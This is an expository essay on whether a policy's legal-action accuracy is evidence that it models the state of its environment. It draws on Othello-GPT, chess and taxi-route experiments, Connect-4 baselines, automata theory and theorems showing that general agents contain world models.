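# Does choosing legal actions show that a learned policy models the state of its world?

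## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A policy is a system that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. The controller of a robot arm is a policy, and so is a sequence model that reads the moves of a board game and predicts the next one. A legal action is one that the environment permits in the current situation. Most environments permit only some actions at any moment. For example, a board game rules out most squares, and a street grid rules out a left turn where no street leads left. A policy trained only on records of past behaviour can choose legal actions almost every time.

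The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small network of the kind used for language. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It nearly always names a legal next move, which may mean that it keeps track of where the discs are. In much of the literature, the question is whether a network has a "world model", a term that still lacks a precise definition, according to *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025).

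### Two strengths of the inference

The strong form of the claim is that a policy can reliably choose legal actions only if it contains something that represents the current state of its environment. The weak form is only that reliably choosing legal actions is evidence of such a representation, and it leaves open how good that evidence is.

Without further premises, the strong form is false. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a programmer could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. A table that pairs every sequence with one legal reply would likewise always give a legal move. It needs fewer than a million rows and stores no board. Defending the strong form requires added premises about the environment, the policy's memory, or the range of situations in which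 the policy acts legally.

The weak form is a matter of comparing probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{model}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{no model}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{model})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{no model})}\times\frac{P(\text{model})}{P(\text{no model})}$$

For tic-tac-toe, the first fraction on the right is about 1 because the table scores as well as any policy that models the board. A perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that a policy models the board. The fraction is higher for Othello, which has far too many possible games for such a table. How much higher depends on what other shortcuts the game offers and whether a network could learn them.

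### Othello, and what its move lists leave out

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The game begins with four discs in the centre, White on E4 and D5 and Black on D4 and E5, and it ends when no legal move remains.

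Othello-GPT receives only the names of the squares where players have placed discs. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. No word records a disc's colour or a flip.

Suppose Black opens with E3. This traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and E5 and turns it black, so White has one disc left, on D5. White's only legal replies are D3, F3 and F5, and each is legal because it traps a black disc against D5. The move list at this point contains only E3, and D5 will never appear in it because that square was occupied before the first move.

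White then replies with D3, which turns the disc on D4 white. On the first move, Black could have played D6, because the white disc on D5 would have been trapped between D6 and the black disc on D4. On Black's second move, D6 is still empty and D5 is still white, but D6 is now illegal because the disc on D4 has changed color. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) contrasts this with chess, where a player can read a knight's location fairly directly from the record of moves.

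The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. The state is the set of facts about the environment that determine which future sequences of actions are possible. In Othello, these facts are the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. Different histories can lead to the same state. For example, the games E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3 end in the same position with White to move, so the same continuations are legal. The legal set of a state is the set of actions that are legal in it.

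Othello is an example of a finite automaton, a world that one can describe by a finite list of states and a rule saying which state each action leads to. The list is long (64 squares with three possible contents allow about 3.4 × 10³⁰ boards, most of which no game can reach), but it is finite and the rule is short. Write $s(h)$ for the state after history $h$, $L(s)$ for the legal set of state $s$, and $\pi(h)$ for the policy's chosen action. The policy is legal at $h$ when

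$$\pi(h)\in L(s(h)).$$

The state appears on the right of this formula because the rules of the game refer to it. The formula does not require the policy to compute $s(h)$ when it chooses an action from $h$, and the dispute is over whether the policy does so.

### Four claims that travel under one name

When someone says that a policy "knows" the state of its world, the sentence can mean any of these:

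1. The policy behaves as if it knew the state.
2. An observer can decode the state from the policy's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce as it processes an input.
3. The policy uses the decoded state to choose its action.
4. The policy also models how the state changes when someone acts.

One way to examine a network's internal workings as well as its behaviour is to train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of the world, such as the content of one board square, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs that were not in its training set, the activations carry information about that property.

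An intervention is an edit to a network's activations during its computation. For example, an edit might change a probe's output for one square from a white disc to a black one. If the network then chooses moves that are legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one, the edited activations influenced its choice.

Kenneth Li has an analogy for this, which Beckmann and Queloz retell. Two friends play Othello by the window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can hear them but cannot see the board, begins to call out legal moves of its own, and this is its behaviour. On its perch the friends find two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the position on the board, which makes the state decodable. They rearrange some seeds, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position, so it was using the seeds. To find out how the crow gets from one position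 to the next, the friends would have to watch what it does with the seeds when it hears another move. It might turn over only those that the move flips. Or it might clear the perch and lay out the position again from the whole list of calls, in which case it has a picture of every position but no rule that leads from one to the next.

One of these claims can be true while another is false, in real models as well as in invented examples. The tic-tac-toe table behaves perfectly but has no representation of the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network in which the state is decodable but unused, because the later layers read only the part of the activations that doesn't carry it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, report a model of Manhattan taxi routes that contains and uses a faithful street map but still makes illegal turns. So neither a legal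 nor an illegal action settles whether a policy models the state.

The term "implicit state model" is best reserved for an internal representation of the state and its changes that the policy uses to choose actions but was not explicitly trained to build.

### A definition that experimenters can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn most of this into mathematics. A world $W$ produces data $X$ through some process of observation $\alpha$. The network maps the data to an output $Y$ in two stages, $f_1$ from $X$ to the internal activations $Z$ and $f_2$ from $Z$ to $Y$. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two functions, $\varphi_1$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that

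$$\varphi_1 = g\circ f_1\circ\alpha.$$

In words, describing the world directly gives the same answer as observing it, running the first half of the network on that observation, and reading off the result. In the paper's example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner. $W$ is the actual living room, $\alpha$ is the camera, and $M$ is the robot's place on a floor plan.

Both functions must come from a class of simple functions, such as linear functions, that the experimenter fixes in advance. Without this restriction, a policy could meet the definition without representing the board, because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could compute the board from any activations that preserve the move list.

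Three further conditions exclude results that are true but uninteresting. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can recover the same information from the raw input. In Othello, for example, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues remark, so occupancy found by a linear probe does not count as learned. This objection does not apply to disc colour, which is not a linear function of the moves. The model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can recover that information from the output, which excludes networks whose task was to report the state. It is *causal* if some aspect of the output that varies, such as which squares the network favours, depends on $M$ in a way that one can state.

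The definition covers only the first three of the four claims. The paper leaves the effects of actions to later work and describes its criteria as relatively weak. According to the paper, the equations will probably hold only approximately in real networks, and an approximate fit is evidence of a model that explains part of the behaviour, while miscellaneous rules of thumb explain the rest.

For a board game, anyone can write $\varphi_1$ down and check it square by square. Nobody can write down the full state of a living room, so the experimenter uses descriptions that people can understand and label, such as "the robot is near the sofa", and has to hope that the chosen description contains what matters for the action. The terms used for Othello also apply to robots and cars, but there the experimenter can't be as certain of the true state.

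### What philosophers add

Philosophers have long asked when an inner structure represents something rather than merely resembling it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from structural correspondence, which holds when internal states can be paired with external things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to fire together.

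Correspondence alone is not enough, because almost any structure matches something. The system must also exploit the correspondence, which Williams splits into two tests. First, the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations. The exact hues of a person's neurons might happen to mirror the layout of a city, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. Second, success at the task must depend on how good the correspondence is. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances between asteroids, but that match would not help the frog catch flies.

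Williams also warns that an inner structure may match the world only because it matches something else that resembles the world. This applies directly to move lists. Every legal Othello move is next to a disc already on the board, so neighbouring squares tend to appear near each other in the records. A network that had learned only which squares tend to follow which might therefore show some board-like geometry without tracking any game.

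*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A state carries information about a feature if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature.

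Yetman's and Williams's accounts differ over whether representation requires some successful behaviour, which matters when judging policies by their mistakes. Yetman requires only that the behaviour be robust, meaning that small disturbances do not upset it. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Similarly, a policy could represent its state well and act badly on it. Williams's account can also allow for errors, but it requires some range of successes that the correspondence explains. Neither account requires the policy to model the effects of its actions, although the structure the policy mirrors may include them, as when Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas count streets as well as intersections.

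### Why the answer matters, and who thinks what

Anyone who deploys a policy knows how it scored in tested situations and must predict how it will act in others. If its choices depend on a represented state that it updates correctly, an observer can predict them after an untested history by working out the state, and can expect the policy to treat the same position the same way however it was reached. The policy may instead combine many local rules. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell describes a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT that found, among others, a unit that fits the rule "if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list, B4 is empty". The rule is correct when someone plays A4, but if someone plays B4 later, it is wrong and other rules must override it. Thousands of such rules may agree in ordinary games, and an observer cannot tell from a high score on those games where the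 rules stop agreeing.

Even a genuine state model supports predictions only within limits. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems is a local model, which works for some states of the world and not others. A change of environment makes prediction harder still. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same correct map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both then receive a full report of the fifteen possible connections in a new environment. One draws a new map, and the other keeps the old one. No question about the old network, however difficult, could have revealed this difference.

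Researchers disagree about different links in this chain. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg contrast their focus on internals with the approach of Keyon Vafa and colleagues and of Yann LeCun, who give more weight to performance. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the words are about. Andrew Ng, whose reading Wu examines, took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. Beckmann and Queloz also credit Othello-GPT with tracking the board, but call it a "fruit fly" experiment in a closed world with perfect information. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, accepts that the network encodes the board and uses it, but doubts that this amounts to an abstract model rather than a large bag of heuristics. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding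 in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree and expects it to be real but fractured, reliable in some areas but not unified by a small set of principles. Beckmann and colleagues would drop the question of whether a network *has* a world model and study the separate capacities by which it represents its surroundings, locates itself and chooses a direction. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, question whether finding a world model would capture what people mean by understanding.

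## What a legal-action score measures

The strength of a legality score as evidence depends on how easily a policy with no model of the state could earn it, and that depends on how the experimenter computes it. The basic recipe is to take $N$ histories $h_1,\dots,h_N$, let the policy choose an action after each one, and count the legal choices:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(h_i)\in L(s(h_i))\big].$$

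The term in the sum is 1 when the chosen action is legal and 0 otherwise, so $A$ is the policy's legal-action accuracy. The formula doesn't specify which histories to use or how to turn a network's probabilities into a single choice, so two experimenters can get very different values of $A$ for the same network.

### Top choices, legal sets and probabilities

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the moves of 200,000 chess games. Their notation writes each move as a starting square and a destination, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. To test the network, they give it a history of 51 to 100 moves and only the starting square of the next move, then check which destination it ranks first. If a bishop stands on f1 and the network ranks g1 first, it has probably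 failed to track which piece is there, because bishops move only diagonally.

Over 1,000 such prompts, the network's first choice was legal 97.7% of the time. It matched the move the player actually made 52.0% of the time, compared with 19.6% for a random choice among the legal destinations. Toshniwal and colleagues also scored the network on the whole set of legal destinations, using R-precision. If a piece has $R$ legal destinations, R-precision is the share of the network's $R$ highest-ranked answers that are legal. The network's R-precision on the same prompts was 85.6%.

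The scores fell to 91.9% and 83.8% when the prompt named a piece that could legally move but that the player did not choose. Such a piece often had no sensible move. The training records contain only moves that someone thought worth making, and Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that such training does not let a network distinguish illegal moves from merely bad ones. A low score on the whole legal set may therefore reflect the habits of chess players rather than a mistake about the board. However, every prompt supplied a starting square with at least one legal move, which made the task easier than choosing a complete move.

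A score for first choices also ignores how much probability the network gives to illegal actions. Write $m(a\mid h)$ for the probability that it assigns to action $a$ after history $h$. The total probability on illegal actions is

$$I(h)=\sum_{a\notin L(s(h))}m(a\mid h).$$

A greedy policy always takes the most probable action. A sampling policy draws an action according to the probabilities, so it acts illegally with probability $I(h)$. Either can score higher. Suppose one legal move has probability 0.6 and several illegal moves share the remaining 0.4. Then the greedy policy always acts legally, and the sampling policy does so 60% of the time. If instead twenty legal moves have probability 0.04 each and one illegal move has 0.2, the greedy policy always acts illegally, while the sampling policy acts legally 80% of the time.

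Balogh and Jelasity trained one network on 16 million human chess games in the usual way, and another on the same games with a target that spread probability evenly over all the legal moves. Each network then played Black, while White made whichever legal move the same network ranked highest. Although the second target teaches the rules more directly, the second network made an illegal move in 90% of games, compared with 29% for the first. This may be because an even spread leaves no legal move far ahead of the illegal ones, so small errors in the probabilities can put an illegal move first.

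Sampling can also produce an illegal action when the model gives such actions very little probability. Beckmann and colleagues sampled rides from their model of Manhattan taxi routes and found that 6% of its illegal turns occurred when the network put a total probability of less than 0.001 on illegal turns. A probability of 0.001 at every turn would still put at least one illegal turn in about 9% of 99-turn rides.

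### Which histories, and what the policy can see

Networks usually do best on histories like those in their training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the original Manhattan networks on turn-by-turn directions between a stated origin and destination. The networks produced valid routes for more than 95% of test pairs drawn from the training distribution, but for only 65% to 80%, depending on the network, of pairs drawn at random from the whole map. For the network trained on random walks, the random pairs were typically 32 moves apart, while training rides started 9 moves from their destination. The score also depends on what counts as a failure. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test on this network, 19% of rides failed to reach the destination, but only 8.5% contained an impossible turn.

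It is hard to predict which histories will lead to more illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity's network trained on ten million games of random legal moves made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the network's own preferred moves, and in 67% when White moved at random. Their network trained on human games did worse against its own preferred moves (29%) than against random ones (11%).

General language models, for which chess is only a small part of the training text, also choose legal moves less reliably in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested several of these models on three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second contained positions reached by playing ten random moves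 for each side from the opening position, and the third had kings and other pieces scattered over an empty board. The rate of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became less familiar, although the rules were the same in all three sets and the prompt described the full position each time.

A model does not need to track the position when the prompt describes it. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes by testing general models on 1,000 positions from real games. The models saw either the board with a list of the legal moves, the board alone, or only the record of moves. The table gives the percentage of answers that were legal.

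| Model | Board and list of legal moves | Board only | Move record only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 85.5 | 68.7 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Thinking | 99.8 | 90.7 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6 | 68.4 | 77.3 |

The first column mainly measures whether a model can copy an item from a list. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 9.8% to 96.2% legal when it received the list. Only the last column requires the model to work out the position from the moves, and even those scores need careful interpretation. GPT-4.1 was no worse without the board than with it, which suggests that its answers didn't depend on the board. Liu and colleagues read its answers and found that it mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, which is closer to guessing than to reconstructing the position. The first three models, which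 write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, all lost accuracy without the board.

The error rates of these 2025 models are no guide to those of current models. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) prints four complete games, each ending in checkmate, in which the company's Fugu system received only its opponent's latest move at each turn after the first. The company selected the games as illustrations, so they show that such play is possible but not how often it occurs.

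A low score can also mislead. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) let models request the current board and a complete list of legal moves at every turn. Models without extended reasoning still failed to submit a valid action within the permitted attempts in 72% of their games, compared with 24% for reasoning models. Because the models could always request the legal moves, these failures reflect difficulty following a procedure and are almost no evidence about whether a model can track a board.

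### Chance, and a game that hides the state

A score also has to be compared with a baseline. Each move in the Manhattan data is one of eight compass directions, and the typical intersection allows two of them, so a blind guess among the eight is legal about 25% of the time. Vafa and colleagues instead used an untrained network, which scored 3%. Its vocabulary also includes the names of thousands of intersections, which are never legal turns. The 25% baseline is fairer, but it is still too low for judging what a network has learned, because a policy can exploit regularities without tracking its location. On a street grid, for example, repeating the last direction would presumably do much better than a blind guess. A network's score should be compared with that of the best policy anyone can build without using the state.

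In some environments even the blind guess is nearly perfect. Vafa and colleagues give the example of cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and $n$ rows until it is full, even if someone makes a line of four. A column is legal until it holds $n$ discs, so the state is just the list of seven counts $(c_1,\dots,c_7)$, each between 0 and $n$.

Now take a policy that ignores the history and picks each column with probability 1/7. If the test draws all count lists with equal probability, each count is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ values from 0 to $n$, and only one of these makes the column illegal. The probability of a legal choice is therefore

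$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}P(c_i<n)=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is 86% with 6 rows and 99.9% with 1,000 rows. Vafa and colleagues state that the guesser predicts a valid move for more than 99% of states at 1,000 rows. This fits a stricter count, the share of states in which the guess cannot fail because no column is full. That share is $(n/(n+1))^7$, which is 99.3% with 1,000 rows but only 34% with 6. The guesser would get a perfect score on a test that covered only the first 1,000 moves of a 1,000-row game, because no column can fill up before the 1,000th move.

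A policy that guesses would score well in any environment where most actions are legal most of the time. A robot arm in an empty workspace may be one example, since almost any small movement is legal until something is in the way. In such an environment, accuracy near 100% is only weak evidence that the policy models its surroundings.

### Exact prediction and nearly exact prediction

There is nevertheless a sense in which legality at each step is enough. Let $C(s)$ be the set of all action sequences, of any length, that are legal from state $s$. Let $C_m(h)$ be the set of sequences that the network can generate after history $h$, meaning that it gives every step a positive probability. The network *recovers* the automaton if

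$$C_m(h)=C(s(h))\quad\text{for every legal history } h.$$

It satisfies *exact next-action prediction* if, for every legal history $h$ and every action $a$,

$$m(a\mid h)>0\iff a\in L(s(h)).$$

Vafa and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent. One direction is immediate because a single action is a sequence of length one. For the other direction, a sequence is legal exactly when each step is legal after the steps before it, so if the network gives positive probability to precisely the legal actions at every step, it can generate precisely the legal sequences.

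The equivalence holds only if prediction is exact after every history and for every action. The Connect-4 guesser with 1,000 rows is wrong for only one in 1,001 state-column pairs, yet it gives the same answer for an empty board and a nearly full one. Its errors occur at full columns, the only places where a single move gives any information about the counts. The proposition does not limit how much of the automaton a model with a small error rate can miss.

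Two further gaps separate the proposition from a claim about internal models. Recovery concerns only the sequences a network can produce, so a large enough lookup table would satisfy it. Real networks also usually give every action some positive probability, so the experimenter must choose a cut-off below which an action counts as rejected. Vafa and colleagues mostly used 0.01.

Balogh and Jelasity use a weaker condition, soundness, which requires only that the policy choose a legal action after every legal history that allows one. A sound policy may ignore most legal actions. They note that, according to earlier theory, no method can in general learn the exact language from sample sequences alone, even for finite automata, while learning to be sound is possible under reasonable assumptions. But no finite sample of games can establish that a chess policy is sound, because soundness requires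 a legal move after every history that allows one.

### How far ahead two states can look the same

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a late-1950s result from formal language theory, explains what a test of single moves can miss. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. According to the theorem, a finite automaton can describe the legal sequences exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class. So for any two different states of this automaton, some sequence of actions is legal from one but not from the other.

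That sequence may be long. For two states $q_1$ and $q_2$, Vafa and colleagues define the *Myhill-Nerode interior* as the set of sequences that are legal from both. The *Myhill-Nerode boundary* is the set of sequences that are legal from $q_1$ but become illegal from $q_2$ only at their last action. Removing that action leaves a sequence in the interior.

In Connect-4 with 6 rows, let $q_1$ have two discs in the first column and $q_2$ three, with every other column empty. Any sequence of three moves is legal from both states, so all 343 of them lie in the interior. Of the 2,401 sequences of four moves, only dropping all four discs into the first column distinguishes the states. This is legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, where the column has room for only three more. With 1,000 rows, an empty board and a board with one disc in the first column allow the same moves until 999 more discs have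 been dropped into that column.

Testing one move at a time therefore cannot distinguish a policy that separates such states from one that confuses them. The effect is also large in trained networks. Vafa and colleagues devised tests of compression and distinction that compare whole continuations, which a later section describes. On the compression test, their network trained on random walks scored 100% when they compared only the next turn and 50% when they compared full continuations.

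### How much information legality requires

Choosing a legal next move requires much less information than identifying the current location. Beckmann and colleagues grouped the 4,516 intersections on their map of Manhattan by which turns are legal there, and found only 104 groups. Identifying one of 4,516 intersections takes $\log_2 4516\approx 12.1$ bits, while identifying one of 104 legal sets takes $\log_2 104\approx 6.7$. A policy could therefore encode every legal turn at its current intersection and still lack almost half the information needed to identify that intersection. A score that counts only the top choice requires even less, because 3 bits are enough to specify one legal direction out of eight. Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations inside the network, which helps it choose legal turns even when it confuses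 one intersection with another.

A policy may have to distinguish more states to know what will be legal later than to know what is legal now. Suppose two intersections both permit only north and east. A policy can treat them alike for one move. But if the street north of one continues north and the street north of the other is a dead end, the policy has to treat them differently to know what will be legal after going north. Formally, call two states 1-equivalent if they have the same legal set. Call them $(k+1)$-equivalent if they have the same legal set and each legal action leads from them to two states that are $k$-equivalent. As $k$ grows, the groups of $k$-equivalent states can split but never merge. In a finite automaton the splitting eventually stops, and the groups that remain are the equivalence classes of the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

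In Connect-4, the legal moves one step ahead depend only on which columns are full, so there are $2^7=128$ groups, or 7 bits. Looking $k$ moves ahead, the free spaces in each column matter only up to $k$, so there are $(k+1)^7$ groups for any $k$ up to the number of rows, $n$. With 1,000 rows, the process ends with $1001^7$ groups, or about 70 bits.

A policy must store these distinctions only if its memory is its only source of information about the past. If it receives each action once and has a fixed-size memory, it can't later distinguish two histories that left it in the same memory state. It must therefore record the difference when it occurs, even if the difference doesn't matter for hundreds of moves. A transformer can process the whole history again at every move, up to its input limit, so it could compute the legal set each time without storing it. A policy that receives the complete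 state, like the chess models given a description of the board, needs no memory to act legally.

Rereading raised the score when Toshniwal and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 games. The network that could attend to the full history chose a legal destination 92.9% of the time. Restricting its attention to the latest 50 symbols, or about 25 moves, reduced this to 86.0%, even though information from earlier moves could still pass from layer to layer. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a fixed-size memory forward from one symbol to the next, reached 73.8%. With 200,000 games the LSTM improved to 93.4%, so a fixed-size memory can support a high score, but it needed more data in these experiments.

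### From single moves to whole games

If a policy chooses a legal action with probability $p$ at each step and its errors are independent, it completes $T$ steps without an illegal action with probability $p^T$. Over 60 moves, a policy with 99.75% accuracy per move completes $0.9975^{60}\approx 86\%$ of games without an illegal move, and one with 99.98% accuracy completes about 99%. Both accuracies round to 100%, but the first policy makes an illegal move in more than ten times as many games.

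The same arithmetic can convert per-game results into per-move accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity's network made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the network's own preferred moves, and in 67% when its opponent played random ones. If the network had made 60 moves in each game and its errors had been independent, about 99.7% of its moves would have been legal in the first case and 98.2% in the second. Reporting only the per-move figures would make the two opponents look almost equally difficult.

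Errors are probably not independent. If a policy plays 1,000 games of 60 moves each and makes 150 illegal moves, its accuracy is 99.75%. If those errors were spread at random, about 140 games would contain at least one. If they came in groups of ten, each within a single game, only 15 games would be affected, and anyone who could recognise those games beforehand would know where not to trust the policy.

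The chess errors that Toshniwal and colleagues classified do cluster by type of position. Of their network's 23 errors on the standard prompts, twelve left the player's own king open to capture, ten were moves through or onto an occupied square, and only one came from losing track of which piece stood on a square. The network never left the king open to capture in the 835 positions where the king was not under attack and the prompt named another piece. It did so in 7 of the 26 positions where the king was already under attack and another piece had to defend it. Such positions were so rare in the sample that an error rate of more than one in four lowered the overall score by less than one percentage point.

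## When competent behaviour provably requires a model

No score on single moves can rule out every policy that lacks a model of the state. A proof could, if it showed that some other kind of success requires such a model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an influential early attempt in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room.

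*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the good regulator theorem establishes less than its title suggests. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its surroundings must respond to each state with one fixed action. The "model" is just this mapping from states to actions, which may give the same action for every state. A robot arm that always holds still has such a mapping, and if holding still is always permitted, it also has perfect legal-action accuracy.

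Recent work fixes this by changing the task so that a policy can't succeed by always giving the same answer. Richens and colleagues require success at many multi-step goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good average performance on tests whose right answers vary, so a fixed answer is often wrong.

### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process. It has states, actions, and a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, which depends only on the present state and action. Richens and colleagues assume finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that never change. They also assume that the process is "communicating", meaning that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The policy observes the state fully and never chooses at random.

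The policy also receives a goal. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and several sequences can be joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

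Success is relative to the best possible policy. A policy $\pi$ has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\text{ achieves }\psi).$$

With $\delta=0.2$, the policy must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves half the time. The theorem states that anyone who can give such a policy goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with error

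$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### A valve with two states

Suppose a policy can push or pull a valve that is either closed or open. Pushing a closed valve opens it with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it closed. Pulling an open valve always closes it. Pushing an open valve or pulling a closed one changes nothing. An experimenter who sees only the policy's choices wants to find the probability that pushing a closed valve opens it.

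The experimenter offers a goal with two branches. The policy can pull first and then open the valve on *at most* $k$ of ten attempts, or push first and then open it on *more than* $k$. The first action only commits the policy to a branch and does not count as an attempt. Since the rest of the task is mechanical, the sensible choice is the branch whose outcome is more likely.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
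|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Push |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Push |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Pull |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Pull |

As $k$ rises, a perfect policy switches from pushing to pulling at $k=7$, which gives an estimate of $7/10$. A policy with failure rate 0.5 may take a branch that is only half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at $k=6$, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

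Each attempt adds two sub-goals, pushing the closed valve and getting a specified result, so ten attempts and the opening action make a goal of depth 21. At a failure rate of 0.5, the theorem allows an error of about 0.20 for this goal and about 0.02 for one with 1,000 attempts. So even a policy that often fails must reflect the probabilities accurately if its failure rate holds for long enough goals. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error shrinks roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n$ plus a term in $1/n$.

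Rare events are an exception. Suppose a push also jams the valve one time in a thousand. In 100 attempts, the chance of no jam is about 90%, so a perfect policy always bets on "at most $k$ jams", even for $k=0$. It would bet the same way if jams never happened, so the experimenter would estimate their probability as zero in both cases. Richens and colleagues accept that a policy with limited depth or a non-zero failure rate need not learn some rare transitions. Those transitions may be the most important ones in a physical system.

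They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's premise. The procedure still worked, with a mean error at the greatest depth of 0.155 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but gives no evidence that a network without a built-in model will acquire one.

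### Policies that pursue only immediate goals

The bound is useless at depth 1, and a second theorem shows that no other method could do better for goals that the next state must satisfy. Even if a policy is optimal for every such goal, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability.

Suppose the valve is closed and the goal is for it to be open at the next step. The policy pushes, and it would do so whether pushing worked 1% of the time or always, because pulling a closed valve never opens it. Its choice shows that pushing is at least as likely as pulling to open the valve, but not how likely. The general proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any choices are compatible with any value of a given probability. Nayebi connects this case with the weakness of the good regulator theorem, because constant policies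 can be good enough when only the immediate result counts.

Choosing a legal action is much like pursuing an immediate goal. Suppose that an illegal move leads to a special "foul" state, after which a new game begins. A legal move then achieves the immediate goal of avoiding that state. Even success at every immediate goal would not determine the transition probabilities, and a legality test covers only this one goal. An observer who knows that the policy never fouls learns that each chosen move is legal, but nothing about the position it leads to or about the other moves. The exact-prediction proposition of Vafa and colleagues supports a much stronger conclusion from single steps because it assumes that every action is correctly classified as legal or illegal after every history.

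The comparison is imperfect because Richens and colleagues give the policy the current state, whereas Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves. Their theorems therefore don't cover working out the state, which may be the hardest part of choosing a legal move.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes several of these assumptions. If the policy may choose at random, its failure rate must be below one half. A policy that tossed a coin between pushing and pulling would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing about the valve. For $N$ attempts, the new bound is

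$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac1N,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For the valve with ten attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, this allows an error of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for a policy that never randomises. With 1,000 attempts, the figures are 0.022 and 0.016.

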